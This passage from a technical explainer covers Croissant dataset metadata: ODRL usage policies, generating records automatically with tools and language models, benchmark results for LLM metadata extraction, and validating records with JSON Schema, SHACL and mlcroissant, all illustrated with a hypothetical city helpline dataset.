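  "odrl:prohibition": {
    "@type": "odrl:Prohibition",
    "odrl:action": { "@id": "helpline:identifyByVoice" }
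  },
  "odrl:obligation": {
    "@type": "odrl:Duty",
    "odrl:action": { "@id": "odrl:delete" },
    "odrl:constraint": {
      "@type": "odrl:Constraint",
      "odrl:leftOperand": { "@id": "odrl:dateTime" },
      "odrl:operator": { "@id": "odrl:lt" },
      "odrl:rightOperand": "2027-01-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `target` line limits the rules to the recordings. `Offer` means these are the city's proposed terms, which no particular user has accepted yet. The type matters because ODRL's default, `Set`, grants no privileges to anyone, according to W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*.

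An agent that plans to match voices can compare its purpose with `helpline:identifyByVoice` and stop if they match. But the city had to invent that term, because the core of ODRL defines only two actions. W3C lets communities define more in an additional specification called a profile, which the software must then support. An agent that has never encountered the city's term can't link it to "speaker verification". MLCommons leaves it to whoever uses a Croissant file to interpret terms from outside vocabularies.

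Similarly, a publisher can limit a permission to one country, but W3C notes that there is no standard way to identify a place. One publisher might link to the Wikidata entry for France while another writes "FR", and a program that supports only one of these identifiers would fail to apply the other publisher's rule.

Rules are also easy to get wrong. MLCommons describes one of its example policies as allowing general research for non-commercial purposes, but the code permits `duo:0000006`, which the example labels as health, medical or biomedical use. A program that reads the code would therefore refuse a linguist whom the description would allow to use the dataset. The non-commercial condition is also incomplete. In a message to the W3C group that was drafting the standard, Steidl (2016) listed a left operand, an operator and a right operand as the required parts of every constraint. The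 example has no left operand, so it doesn't state what must equal "non-commercial".

W3C defines an "ODRL Validator" as a system that checks whether a policy has the right properties and types of value. A validator could report the missing operand, but it couldn't detect the wrong research code, because that code is valid. It also doesn't check whether anyone obeys the policy.

### Whether software can enforce the rules

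MLCommons says that Croissant's usage policies allow "automated enforcement of consent and licensing". The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped write version 1.1, goes further, saying that AI agents can automatically verify whether a dataset is "legally and ethically permitted" for their specific use.

The table applies this to the helpline's policy, assuming that the program has all the terms and that users state their purpose before downloading anything.

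| Actual plan | Declared purpose | Program's decision | Is the decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university studies how callers describe debt | Research | Allow | Yes |
| A security company matches callers to other recordings | Voice identification | Refuse | Yes |
| The same company has the same plan but hides it | Research | Allow | No |
| A software company tests a product before launch | Research | Allow | It depends on what the city means by research |
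| A charity trains its telephone volunteers | Teaching | The policy has no matching rule | It depends on what the city would want |

The program works well when users are honest and the policy clearly covers their plans. An agent that compares hundreds of datasets can apply the rule to each one without skipping the small print. This probably prevents many accidental breaches, though none of the announcements includes a test of it.

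The security company gets past the rule by changing one word in its declared purpose, because the program compares that purpose with the policy but cannot detect what happens to the recordings afterwards. It also cannot confirm that the company meets its duty to delete them. An agent can put a reminder in the company's calendar for December 2026, but the city will not know whether anyone deleted the files.

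The software company could honestly call its work research, since its engineers form hypotheses, run experiments and perhaps publish the results, but they also hope to sell the product. Neither the code `duo:0000042` nor its label, "General Research Use", specifies whether such work counts as research. Two agents could reach opposite decisions from identical metadata, depending on how their developers defined research. The city could reduce the problem by adding a sentence to the policy, such as "Research includes product testing only if you publish the results". A person or a language model could apply that sentence, but a program that only compares codes could not.

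The agent's developers have to choose a default for uses that the policy does not cover, such as the charity's. If the agent allows them all, publishers must anticipate every harmful use, but refusing them would block harmless users such as the charity. It would be better to pass such cases to a named person at the city, although enforcement would then no longer be fully automatic.

Even a perfect policy works only if people use software that reads it. The policy states the terms of use but cannot block downloads, because the Croissant record contains the address of `audio.tar` and anyone can paste that into a browser.

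Locking the data would require the city to control access to it. NeurIPS (2026) accepts such controls for ethically sensitive data but treats them as exceptional. Its example is PhysioNet, a medical data platform whose users must first learn how to handle data about people and agree to the platform's rules. The access process must be open to a large part of the public, give access quickly and stay in operation for many years, requirements that would be hard for a city helpline to meet.

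Controlled access can't stop someone from lying either, but it gives the city a record of who has copies and what terms they accepted. In December 2026, the city could write to each of them about the deletion date. If the recordings later turned up in a voice-matching product, the city would know whom to ask first.

The claim about what is "ethically permitted" is the weakest. The helpline's policy permits research on all 12,000 calls, so an agent would approve a study of the callers who didn't understand the notice. Someone who read the biases entry might ask whether those callers had agreed to the research.

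## Filling in the fields automatically

Writing the helpline's record by hand would take a long time, but software can do part of the work. Some values are in the data files, such as the size of `audio.tar` and the column names in `calls.csv`. A program can read these and get the same result every time. Other values, such as the reason for the eleven days without recordings, are in papers, emails and notes. Extracting those requires a language model, which may misread the text or invent an answer.

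### Reading the data files

Croissant Baker, which Al Attrach and colleagues released in May 2026, generates a record from a folder of files in four stages. It runs on the publisher's own computer, so a hospital that is not allowed to upload its data can still describe it.

1. Discovery: the program lists every file in the folder and computes its size and checksum.
2. Dispatch: it chooses a handler, a component that can read one format, for each file. The file's extension isn't always enough. A `.json` file may contain ordinary JSON or medical records in the FHIR format, so the program looks inside for a label that FHIR files contain.
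3. Extraction: the handler reads the column names, data types and number of rows, or the dimensions of an image. For medical scans, it reads only the header and leaves the image alone.
4. Generation: the program assembles the Croissant entries, adds what the publisher typed in, such as the description and licence, and runs a validator on the result.

Every value therefore comes either from the files or from a person. The program took 32 seconds on a laptop to describe a version of MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database, spread over 374 files. Writing a record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes for an ordinary dataset.

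The helpline would benefit less. The built-in handlers don't cover sound recordings or TAR archives, so the program would describe `calls.csv` and skip `audio.tar`. It also doesn't infer links between tables, so the city would still have to write the join between recordings and rows.

Even the table needs checking, because a program that infers types may declare `call_id` as a whole number, which would break the join with the file names. Text is the right type for the helpline's identifiers, although Al Attrach and colleagues count it as an error when Kaggle declares numeric identifiers as text.

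### How well the types match

Al Attrach and colleagues tested the program by comparing its records with reference records for the same data. They define three measures. Let R be the set of fields in the reference record and M the set of fields that appear in both records. |R| and |M| are the numbers of fields in each set.

```
field recovery          = |M| / |R|
strict type agreement   = (fields in M with identical types) / |M|
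semantic type agreement = (fields in M with the same kind of type) / |M|
```

Suppose the reference record for `calls.csv` has four columns, and a program finds all of them except `language`. It gives `topic` the same type as the reference. It gives `duration_s` the type `cr:Int64` where the reference has `sc:Integer`, but both types declare a whole number. It wrongly declares `call_id` as a number. Field recovery is 3/4. Among the three columns found, strict agreement is 1/3 and semantic agreement is 2/3.

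Both kinds of type agreement cover only the matched fields, so they are hard to interpret without the field recovery figure. A program that found only `topic` would score 100% on both but have a field recovery of 25%.

For the main test, Al Attrach and colleagues drew 25 datasets at random from 11 subject areas in the NeurIPS 2025 datasets track. The program produced valid records for 24 of them. It had no handler for the format of the other dataset, so it stopped with a message. Semantic agreement was 97.9% on 235 matched fields, but there is no recovery figure for this test.

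| Data | Source of the reference types | Fields compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 datasets from NeurIPS 2025 | Croissant records submitted with the papers | 235 | 97.9%, semantic |
| 55 datasets from Open Targets, a resource for drug research | Croissant records from the data's producer | 819 | 97.4%, semantic |
| FHIR records of 10 invented patients | The FHIR specifications | 406 | 97.8%, strict |

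All the NeurIPS datasets in the test came from Hugging Face, which generates Croissant records automatically. Al Attrach and colleagues call the submitted records "producer Croissants" but do not say whether people or the platform wrote them. If the platform did, the 97.9% agreement shows mainly that two programs read the same files in the same way. Mistakes made by both programs would count as agreement, and columns the platform left out would not affect the score.

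The other two tests are more convincing. For Open Targets, the program found all 819 field names. Its types differed from the producer's in 21 columns, which held whole numbers but were declared as decimals, so its types may well be correct. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the files were in Parquet, a format that stores column names and types with the data. The FHIR test had the most independent reference, since a published standard defines the types. Eight of the nine mismatches were web addresses that the standard treats as plain text.

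### What the platforms get wrong

Hugging Face and Kaggle generate their records only after the publisher uploads the data. Besides the missing record sets described earlier, Al Attrach and colleagues found several kinds of error in their seven test uploads.

Some automatically filled fields gave the wrong data type. An intensive-care dataset records times as minutes since the patient's admission, but Kaggle labelled four of these columns as dates. Software that relies on the label could try to read "95" as a calendar date. In the MIMIC-IV sample, Kaggle labelled every column containing a date and time as a date only, which loses the order of events within a day.

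The structure was sometimes wrong too. Hugging Face described five tables, with 83 columns in total, as a single table with 25 columns. Kaggle gave one checksum for the whole archive and Hugging Face gave a placeholder link, so users could not check individual files. Kaggle was better than Croissant Baker at recognising columns of web addresses in another medical dataset.

A publisher who uses a platform's record should therefore first check the identifiers, dates and number of tables. Someone who knows the data can easily spot errors in these fields, but a validator will accept them.

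### Extracting answers from papers

No handler can determine why the city removed some calls. For a published dataset, the best source for such facts is often the paper that introduced the dataset. In October 2026, Arda and colleagues tested how well language models can fill in 30 Croissant fields from these papers.

They collected 602 papers, mostly about popular datasets on Hugging Face, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, fill in all the fields. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers compared the model's answers with the text. At least three people rated each answer as correct, partially correct or not correct, which produced 9,595 ratings of 3,060 answers. The raters were unanimous on 61.5% of the answers, and a majority vote settled 95%. Nobody checked the model's answers for the other 500 papers.

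On average, papers document 19.2 of the 30 fields. Almost all give the dataset's name, description and creators, but of the 102 checked papers, only 24% state its licence and 13% explain how the creators handled missing data. A good system therefore has to recognise when a paper doesn't contain the information for a field.

Arda and colleagues scored 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers. They used fixed rules for the ten basic fields and a language model as judge for the 20 RAI fields. In a sample of 200 answers, the judge agreed with people 71.5% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Most of its errors came from scoring too leniently. A system loses points if it fills in a field the paper does not document, but gains nothing if it correctly leaves the field empty.

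Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best composite score, which averages all 30 fields on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.709. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.699, too close to tell which is better, and the weakest model scored 0.391. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score would probably be higher today.

### Why one request worked best

The winning system sent the model the whole paper and asked for all 30 fields at once. Arda and colleagues also tried four agent designs that split the work into steps. The table compares the systems, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fourth column gives the share of RAI fields that a system left empty even though the paper contained the answer.

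| Design | How it works | Score | Answers missed | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | One request for all the fields | 0.709 | 2.4% | $0.13 |
| ReAct | The model chooses its next step, such as searching the paper | 0.652 | 13.4% | $0.26 |
| Parallel Specialists | Five requests read the whole paper, each for one group of fields | 0.647 | 10.9% | $0.73 |
| Triage + Critique | The system predicts which fields the paper covers, extracts answers and removes long ones whose supporting quotation it cannot find | 0.624 | 14.8% | $0.21 |
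| Locator-Extractor | The system selects passages for each group of fields and reads only those | 0.566 | 12.9% | $0.20 |

Single-pass extraction also beat every agent design with the two other models that the team tried, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When separate requests fill in different fields, a fact that belongs in several fields can be left out of one. The paper on MMLU, a set of exam questions for testing language models, mentions that graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions. In the Parallel Specialists design, other requests recorded the students under data collection and the annotation protocol, but the request for annotators' demographics left that field empty. A model that fills in all the fields together can detect the omission.

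Triage + Critique missed the most answers because its designers made it cautious. A publisher might accept more blanks in return for fewer unsupported answers, but the design was still well behind the single pass on the composite score, which also penalises unsupported answers.

When volunteers found fault with an answer, they marked it as incomplete in 43.0% of ratings, as information in the wrong field in 19.5% and as invented in 9.7%. These figures describe first drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, not the systems in the table. Invented answers are rarer than incomplete ones but more serious, because the information in an incomplete answer is still true. Arda and colleagues also warn that the systems tend to fill in fields the paper does not document, which is especially harmful for biases and sensitive information.

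Some low scores are due more to ambiguity in the schema than to the model's ability. The volunteers had disagreed over the term "publisher", and it apparently caused trouble for the systems too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.62 on this field in a single pass and 0.06 as Parallel Specialists. The gap is so large that the two prompts probably led the model to interpret the word differently.

### Reference answers that began as model output

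Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the reference answers in this benchmark. The volunteers then corrected the drafts, though most of the ratings accepted the draft as fully correct. When Arda and colleagues scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 against these answers, it got 0.861, far above every other system, so they left it out of the ranking.

To measure the effect, they repeated the annotation for ten papers, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4.

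| Model | Score when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the drafts | Score when GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.608 | 0.678 |

Writing the drafts raised one model's score by about 0.19 and the other's by about 0.26. By comparison, the first and tenth single-pass systems in the main ranking are 0.18 apart. Related models also gained a little, so GPT-5.4 Mini nearly caught up with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Apart from the two models that wrote drafts, the systems stayed in much the same order, and single-pass extraction still scored higher than the agent designs. The comparison between designs is therefore more reliable than the comparison between companies' models.

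The size of the effect suggests that many fields have several acceptable answers and that reviewers tend to keep the one they are shown. If so, a careful reader might accept more of the answers than the score of 0.709 implies, because an answer can lose points for differing from a draft that was merely acceptable. The experiment also suggests that when a person checks a record written by a model, they may approve answers they would never have written.

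### Other generators

Several other systems write data cards in free text instead of filling in Croissant fields. An early one, CardGen (2024), searches a dataset's paper and code repository with a fixed list of questions. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test for such systems, with 2,541 sets of documents, each containing a paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page. The test gives the systems only the paper and compares their cards with reference cards based on all three documents.

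Completeness here is the share of fields filled in the reference card that the generated card also fills, whether or not the answer is correct. The best system reached 0.702 for data cards and 0.786 for model cards, which describe trained models. Zhang and colleagues think data cards are harder because papers often treat the dataset as secondary and say little about privacy or maintenance.

These scores have the same weakness as CroissantMiner's, probably to a greater degree. Three small models drafted the reference cards and two larger ones edited them. People rated a sample of 100 but did not correct each card. The best system, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have helped it. However, one of the two editors scored near the bottom, so helping to make the cards did not guarantee a good score.

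In the drafts, the three small models wrote very similar text about ethical considerations, mostly because the documents had little on the subject and the models used the same stock phrases instead. So if three models give the helpline the same answer about bias, the city shouldn't take their agreement as confirmation.

A more worrying approach is to fill the gaps with text from other datasets' cards. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first searches the paper, then fills any remaining fields by combining text from the cards of similar datasets. It never copies details such as contact addresses, but it treats intended uses and limitations as reasonable to infer. For the helpline, it might copy a warning about background noise from another call-centre dataset, even though the helpline recordings have none, and omit the fact that the notice played in only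 one language.

Two language models used as judges ranked these generated data cards above cards that people had checked and edited, but two groups of human evaluators rated the human-checked cards higher. The first group gave the generated cards an average of 3.34 out of 5 and the human-checked cards 3.59. The second group's averages were 2.74 and 3.70.

Gan, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More?*, found a similar problem with short descriptions. They had four small models describe 252 datasets from London's open data portal, using the title alone, the title with column names, or both with some sample rows. For all four models, a model judge gave the highest average score to the descriptions based on the title alone. These descriptions were fluent and seemed complete, but could include details that no one can learn from a title, such as how often the publisher updates the data. Gan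 and colleagues caution that the scores do not measure factual accuracy, and advise publishers to supply provenance separately.

Results for model cards are somewhat better. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) generated cards for 48 popular models and found 26 of them entirely correct. Each model's paper was the most useful input, so a dataset without a paper, like the helpline's, gives an LLM much less to work with.

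Some newer tools focus on missing metadata. *SetGo* (2026), an open-source toolkit from July, assesses a dataset's metadata before publication and can send the result to Hugging Face or a CKAN portal. It writes records in the older Croissant 1.0 format.

### What to generate, draft and leave empty

Arda and colleagues do not consider their best system good enough to work unattended, so they recommend that it write a draft and send uncertain fields back to the authors. Their results for the five text entries NeurIPS requires show which ones authors should check most carefully.

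| Entry | Checked papers that document it | Score of the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 100% | 0.98 |
| Limitations | 95% | 0.87 |
| Social impact | 66% | 0.70 |
| Biases | 74% | 0.66 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 0.53 |

Both the papers and the model do worst on the last entry, where a mistake could do the most harm to the people in the data.

1. Generate everything that the files can settle, once the files are final. This covers sizes, checksums, column names, types and row counts. Someone who knows the table then checks the identifiers, dates and units. The city should run the program again after every change to the files and never edit a checksum by hand.

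2. Have people write the most sensitive entries before they see any draft. The helpline manager describes the personal information and likely biases, and a lawyer enters the licence and terms of use. A model can then compare their text with the city's notes and point out omissions. This order avoids the pull of a plausible draft.

3. Draft the remaining text from all the notes at once. The model should get the wording of the notice, the labelling instructions, the agency's contract and the log of the recorder's breakdown in a single request, with a definition of each field. For "publisher", the definition might be "the organisation that released the files, not the website that hosts them". Nobody has tested this on a city's internal notes, and the results for research papers may not carry over.

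4. Ask for a supporting quotation with each answer. A program can check that the quotation really occurs in the notes and flag the answer if it does not. This catches some inventions, but a real quotation can still support the wrong conclusion. The log may show that the recorder failed on 3 March without showing that this caused the whole gap.

5. Leave a field empty if no source contains the answer. A model can report only that it found nothing. A person then has to decide whether the right entry is "unknown", "withheld" or "not applicable", or go and find out. Text from similar datasets and agreement between models are not sources.

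6. Have a named person correct and approve the draft. Reviewers should look for missing details first, such as the six helpline staff among the annotators, because incomplete answers are the most common fault. The provenance entries can record which text a model drafted and who approved it.

The model costs about 13 cents per paper. Most of the expense is the time people spend reviewing the result, so it makes sense for them to focus their checking on the entries in the lower half of the table.

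### Whether a generated record defeats the purpose

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to answer the datasheet questions themselves so that they would think about them. Fields that come from the files, such as checksums, can be filled in automatically without losing this benefit, because creators learn little from typing them.

Moving a paper's discussion of biases into a Croissant field neither adds to nor takes away from the thinking the authors did when they wrote it. If the paper has no such discussion, a generator that does not invent text leaves the field empty, which shows the authors what they have not considered. A generator that fills the field with a reasonable-sounding paragraph hides this gap where the authors most needed to think.

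Reviewing a draft also takes less thought than answering a question. The volunteers in CroissantMiner were careful, experienced in machine learning and told to look for errors, yet the choice of drafting model still had a large effect on their final answers. A tired author two days before the NeurIPS deadline will probably change even less. However, most of the practitioners whom Heger and colleagues observed gave very short answers when they had to write everything themselves, so without a draft to review, authors would often give one-word answers.

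Timing may matter more than who writes the text. If the city had run the same model on its project plan in December 2024, the draft would have had blanks for the languages of the notice and for what happens to the calls of people who object, and the manager could still have decided both. No study has yet tested generators this way, though a test would need little more than a project plan and the same prompt.

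## Validating a metadata record

Once people have corrected the helpline's draft record, the city can run a validator on it before publishing. A validator applies only the rules someone has written for it. Rules vary in what they can express, how they treat missing values, and which faults they allow with a warning.

### Rules in JSON Schema

JSON Schema describes the permitted layout of a JSON file. This schema covers two fields of the helpline's record:

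```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["license", "distribution"],
  "properties": {
    "license": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
    "distribution": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "properties": {
          "sha256": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{64}$" }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `required` line makes a validator reject a record with no licence or no list of files. It checks only that these fields exist, so the schema uses `minLength` to reject an empty licence. The `pattern` line requires a SHA-256 checksum to be 64 hexadecimal digits. A file without a checksum still passes, because no `required` line lists `sha256`.

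These rules depend on how the publisher arranges the JSON. Croissant allows several licences, but this schema accepts only text for the licence, so it rejects a record that gives two in a list. JSON-LD also allows different spellings of one property, such as `license` and `sc:license`, which a JSON Schema validator treats as unrelated fields.

### Rules in SHACL

SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a W3C standard, avoids both problems. Software first converts the record into a graph, in which every property has its full web address, so the two spellings become the same. A "shape" then states what the graph must contain. This one, without its prefix definitions, requires a licence:

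```turtle
ex:DatasetShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass sc:Dataset ;
  sh:property [ sh:path sc:license ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

The second line selects every dataset in the graph, and the third requires each one to have at least one licence. Many simple rules can be written in either language.

| Rule | JSON Schema | SHACL |
|---|---|---|
| The record must have a licence | `required` | `sh:minCount 1` |
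| The number of annotators must be at least 1 | `minimum` | `sh:minInclusive` |
| The collection type must be on a fixed list | `enum` | `sh:in` |

A shape can also fail without anyone noticing. Publishers write schema.org addresses with either `http` or `https`, and SHACL treats the two as different. If the shape uses one and the record uses the other, the shape selects no datasets and reports no violations.

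The best protection is to test the rules on records with known faults. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (Chernov, 2026) reports such a test for a Croissant extension that lets a program check conditions of use before it runs a job on a dataset. The SHACL shapes caught eight of 13 kinds of planted defect. One they missed was a pair of conditions with the same name, each valid by itself. SHACL can compare the two only through an extension that runs database queries, which Chernov avoided because nothing limits how long they take. The other four were wrong values inside a block of JSON that the conversion keeps as a single unit, so the shapes could not check them. A separate program that reads the JSON directly caught all five.

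The helpline's record embeds its table of splits as JSON too, so a shape would probably miss a misspelled `cr:TestSplit`.

Chernov also found a defect in Croissant itself. The `conformsTo` property should link to the specification version that a record follows. But Croissant's standard `@context` does not mark the value as a link, and it sets English as the default language, so the conversion turns the address into English text. Software that works with the graph then cannot follow the link. If the city writes the value as a proper link, the graph is correct, but MLCommons' validator compares the value as text, fails to recognise the version and reports errors. Chernov reported the problem to MLCommons and wrote shapes that accept either form.

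The default language also affects controlled vocabularies. Suppose a shape requires the collection type to be on a list that includes "Surveys". The record's value becomes "Surveys" with an English language tag, which does not match the untagged "Surveys" in the list, so SHACL validation rejects a correct value.

Despite these difficulties, FAIR² uses SHACL to check Croissant records, and Benjelloun and colleagues supply shapes for Croissant Tasks.

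### When a missing value is an error

JSON-LD comes from linked data, a way of publishing in which anyone can add facts about the same thing on another page. Under this "open-world" reading, a licence missing from the helpline's record is unknown, since the city may have published it elsewhere. Given a rule that every dataset has a licence, reasoning software would infer that some unnamed licence exists instead of reporting an error.

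Validators treat a metadata record as complete (a "closed-world" reading). JSON Schema and SHACL both count only the values in the record, so a record with no licence fails a rule that requires one.

The US government's data catalogue treats a missing modification date and a badly formatted one as separate kinds of error. Its help page *Harvest Error* gives the message "'modified' is a required property" for a record without the date. The distinction is helpful because the publisher has to find out a missing date but only has to retype a badly formatted one.

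Arda and colleagues test whether language models extract metadata faithfully from a paper, so their reference answers contain only information given in the paper. If the licence appears only on the dataset's web page, the correct answer is a blank. The same blank would be an error in a NeurIPS submission, because NeurIPS wants a record that people can use without the paper.

In the papers that volunteers checked, 35.6% of the values for RAI fields were missing, compared with 11.9% for the basic fields. A validator that requires every RAI field would therefore report errors for more than a third of those values. Authors can clear such an error by finding the missing information or by entering arbitrary text.

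Requiring a licence is reasonable, since the publisher can always choose one. But nobody may have checked the dataset for biases. A good rule would require the biases field but accept "unknown" as a value, so that authors don't have to make up an answer to avoid a validation error.

### What the mlcroissant library tests

MLCommons' Python library for Croissant checks a record in two stages, which Conforti, Vanschoren and colleagues (2026), in *mlcroissant*, call static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis uses only the record. It looks for problems such as a missing mandatory field or a mistake in the record's logic. Dynamic analysis downloads the files and tries to produce examples from them. The city would run one command for each:

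```
mlcroissant validate --jsonld helpline.json
mlcroissant load --jsonld helpline.json --record_set examples --num_records 10
```

If `validate` finds an error, it lists the problems and returns exit code 1, which signals to other software that the command failed. If it finds only warnings, it displays them, prints "Done" and returns 0. A script that checks only the exit code would treat a record with fifteen warnings the same as one with none. rocrate-validator, a similar tool for RO-Crate, sorts its rules into required, recommended and optional, and lets users filter by these levels.

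The library's documentation does not list which omissions cause errors and which cause warnings, but some early logs contain examples. Durbin (2024) started a discussion, *Croissant Editor*, in which Dataverse developers tried the validator on records from Hugging Face and Kaggle days after Croissant's release.

Hugging Face's record for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, produced five errors and three warnings. All five errors arose because Hugging Face had given the record's two file entries types from schema.org instead of Croissant's own types, so the library did not recognise the files, and every reference to them failed too. One of the developers fixed the errors by changing two prefixes. To clear the warnings, the developer added a version number, that day's date as the publication date, and the citation "TEST", and the record passed. The number of errors is therefore a poor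 guide to how much is wrong with a record, and a record without warnings may still contain meaningless information.

Kaggle's record for a dataset about laptops produced 15 warnings, 13 of them for columns without a description. Its one error was reported as a missing checksum, although the record had one of an older type, MD5, which has 32 digits. When the developer changed the label to `sha256`, apparently without computing a new value, the record passed. A similar mistake would explain the 32-digit checksums in the introductory example of MLCommons' specification. The `pattern` rule above would catch both mistakes.

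In these logs, a missing checksum is an error and a missing publication date is a warning. The MLCommons specification now requires the date and makes checksums optional. The library has changed since 2024, with version 1.1.0 released in April 2026, but its errors may still not match the specification's requirements.

Sources also disagree about how the library handles broken references. In the 2024 logs, the library reported an error when it could not find a referenced file. FAIR² reports that when a file's identifier doesn't match, the library drops the column's source and the records become impossible to load, all "without any validation error". The two accounts may describe different versions. The city can check its own version by deliberately misspelling an identifier.

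The library can also fail on records that are correct linked data. According to FAIR², it crashes if a record lists an organisation once and refers to it from several places. The helpline's record would cause this if it listed the city once and referred to it as both the creator and the source of the terms of use. FAIR² advises publishers to repeat the full entry in each place, without an identifier. The record then loads, but software can no longer identify the entries as the same organisation.

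Unknown properties do not make validation fail. MIT-LCP, the laboratory behind Croissant Baker, adds some of its own properties to RAI records and notes that mlcroissant "accepts the properties but does not read them". Misspelled RAI field names probably pass too.

Loading the data reveals faults that static analysis cannot, though not always clearly. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Possible issue of contentUrl in croissant file of the dataset*, a user describes an automatically generated metadata record that gave a warning about a file pattern and then loaded no data. The user suspected that the metadata contained a wrong address. Anyone who runs `load` should therefore check that it returns some data records.

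### Eight faults in the helpline's record

Suppose the city copies its record and plants eight faults in the copy. The table shows the level at which a check could catch each fault.

| Fault | What the city does | Level | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing comma | Deletes the comma after the dataset's name | Syntax | Any JSON parser |
| No licence | Deletes the `license` line | Schema | A rule that requires the field |
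| Undefined field | Takes the topics from `calls/subject`, which doesn't exist | Cross-reference | A search for the identifier in the record |
| Renamed column | Renames `topic` to `category` in `calls.csv` and updates that file's checksum | File | An attempt to load the column |
| Wrong checksum | Changes one digit of the checksum for `audio.tar` | File | A download and a new calculation |
| Wrong size | Writes "15,000 calls" in the description | Cross-reference or file | A comparison with the declared total or with the rows, once someone has extracted the number from the text |
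| "Biases: none" | Replaces the entry on biases with "None" | Outside | Someone who knows that the notice played in only one language |
| False consent statement | Adds "All callers consented" to the entry on personal information | Outside | An examination of the notice and perhaps interviews with callers |

The city would discover these faults in stages. A parser stops at the missing comma, so the first report contains only that error. Once the comma is fixed, static analysis should find the undefined field and the missing licence, though the licence may produce only a warning. The `validate` command then prints "Done", because it does not open the data files. The `load` command should find the wrong checksum and the renamed column if the city loads `examples`, which needs both files. If the city loaded only `calls`, the library would not need to download `audio.tar`.

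MLCommons' introductory example similarly has several faults. It is missing a comma, and another error appears only after someone adds it. A `key` refers to `hash`, but the field's identifier is `images/hash`.

After five repairs, the library has nothing left to report, and the record still contains three false statements.

The description is the easiest of these to check. A program could look for numbers in the text and compare them with the row count of 12,000. But it would raise false alarms, for example if the city wrote that it had chosen the 12,000 calls from a total of 15,000, so a person should look at each mismatch.

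A rule against the word "none" would catch the entry on biases, but an author could get past it by writing "We have not identified any biases" instead. The rule would also reject some true answers, such as "none" for a list of the first thousand prime numbers. Software could at least flag that 960 of the helpline calls are in other languages and prompt the author to reconsider.

To help readers check the consent statement, the city could publish the notice, the language it was in and the dates when it played. A reader could then compare these details with the 960 calls and doubt that everyone had consented.

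With `--num_records 10`, the library reads only ten records, so a duration of "4 min" in row 9,000 could pass. The city should therefore load the whole dataset once before publishing. When a column name is wrong, the city should find out why before changing the record. The validator for Psych-DS, a standard for describing datasets, reports any column missing from the metadata and offers a corrected list to paste in. This is convenient if someone only renamed the column, but if `category` contains new labels with different definitions, pasting in the new name would hide the change.

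### NeurIPS makes validation compulsory

The largest test of compulsory validation so far is the datasets track at NeurIPS. In 2024 the conference only encouraged authors to submit a Croissant file, and many found this burdensome. In *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) announced that the file would be compulsory from 2025. They argued that reviewers judge datasets inconsistently without clear guidelines and automated checks, and that hosting platforms had made it "effortless" to generate metadata.

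*Assessment of metadata descriptors of AI-ready datasets* reports that some Croissant records from Hugging Face, OpenML and Kaggle lacked mandatory properties, so relying on the platforms alone had not been enough to ensure complete records. Bolleman, Castro and colleagues searched the records at a workshop in November 2024, but they do not report how many were incomplete.

The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025. In a review of that year, NeurIPS reports that most accepted papers had the required metadata but that the first versions had gaps.

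| Missing field | Share |
|---|---|
| Licence | 11.9% |
| Description | 4.9% |
| Web address | 3.5% |
| Name | Under 1% |

More than 80% of accepted papers used one of four large platforms, which probably explains part of this pattern. A platform needs a name to create a dataset's page and gives the page an address automatically, but only the publisher can choose the licence. Authors may also overlook a missing licence if their validator gives a warning and then prints "Done".

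Few submissions included RAI fields, which were optional that year and which the platforms did not generate. Most of the metadata that authors submitted was either required by the conference or filled in automatically by software.

After telling authors which papers it had accepted, NeurIPS surveyed both authors and reviewers. It received answers from 851 authors and 155 reviewers.

| Group | Answer | Share |
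|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hosting the dataset went smoothly | 82% |
| Authors | The hosting and metadata rules were effective in improving quality standards | 63% |
| Authors | The new requirements made reviews fairer or more thorough | 58% |
| Reviewers | The datasets were easy to access | 77% |
| Reviewers | The checklist helped them assess submissions more efficiently | 70% |
| Reviewers | The automated metadata reports were useful or very useful | 69% |
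| Reviewers | They did not inspect the dataset directly | 11% |

Authors who had difficulty generating the metadata mentioned datasets of a terabyte or more, platform rate limits, and failures of automatic Croissant generation for complex datasets. A quarter of the authors thought review quality needed improvement, and some complained that reviewers relied on AI-generated feedback.

The survey is good evidence that the checks were bearable and saved reviewers some work, but weak evidence that they improved the documentation. The 155 reviewers who responded are about 6% of the track's 2,680, and those who cared about metadata were probably more likely to answer. NeurIPS also did not compare the records' quality with that of the 2024 records. The reviewers who judged datasets from the paper alone are a particular concern, because an automated report with no errors may make it seem safe not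 to inspect the data.

### The rules for 2026

For 2026, Vanschoren and colleagues also made the eight RAI entries mandatory. Authors can test their file with an online validator before submitting it, and reviewers receive the same information. NeurIPS lists four checks, which closely match the levels in this example.

| Check | Level | Planted faults it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| The file is valid JSON | Syntax | Missing comma |
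| The file passes Croissant validation | Schema and cross-reference | Undefined field, and the missing licence if the validator treats it as an error |
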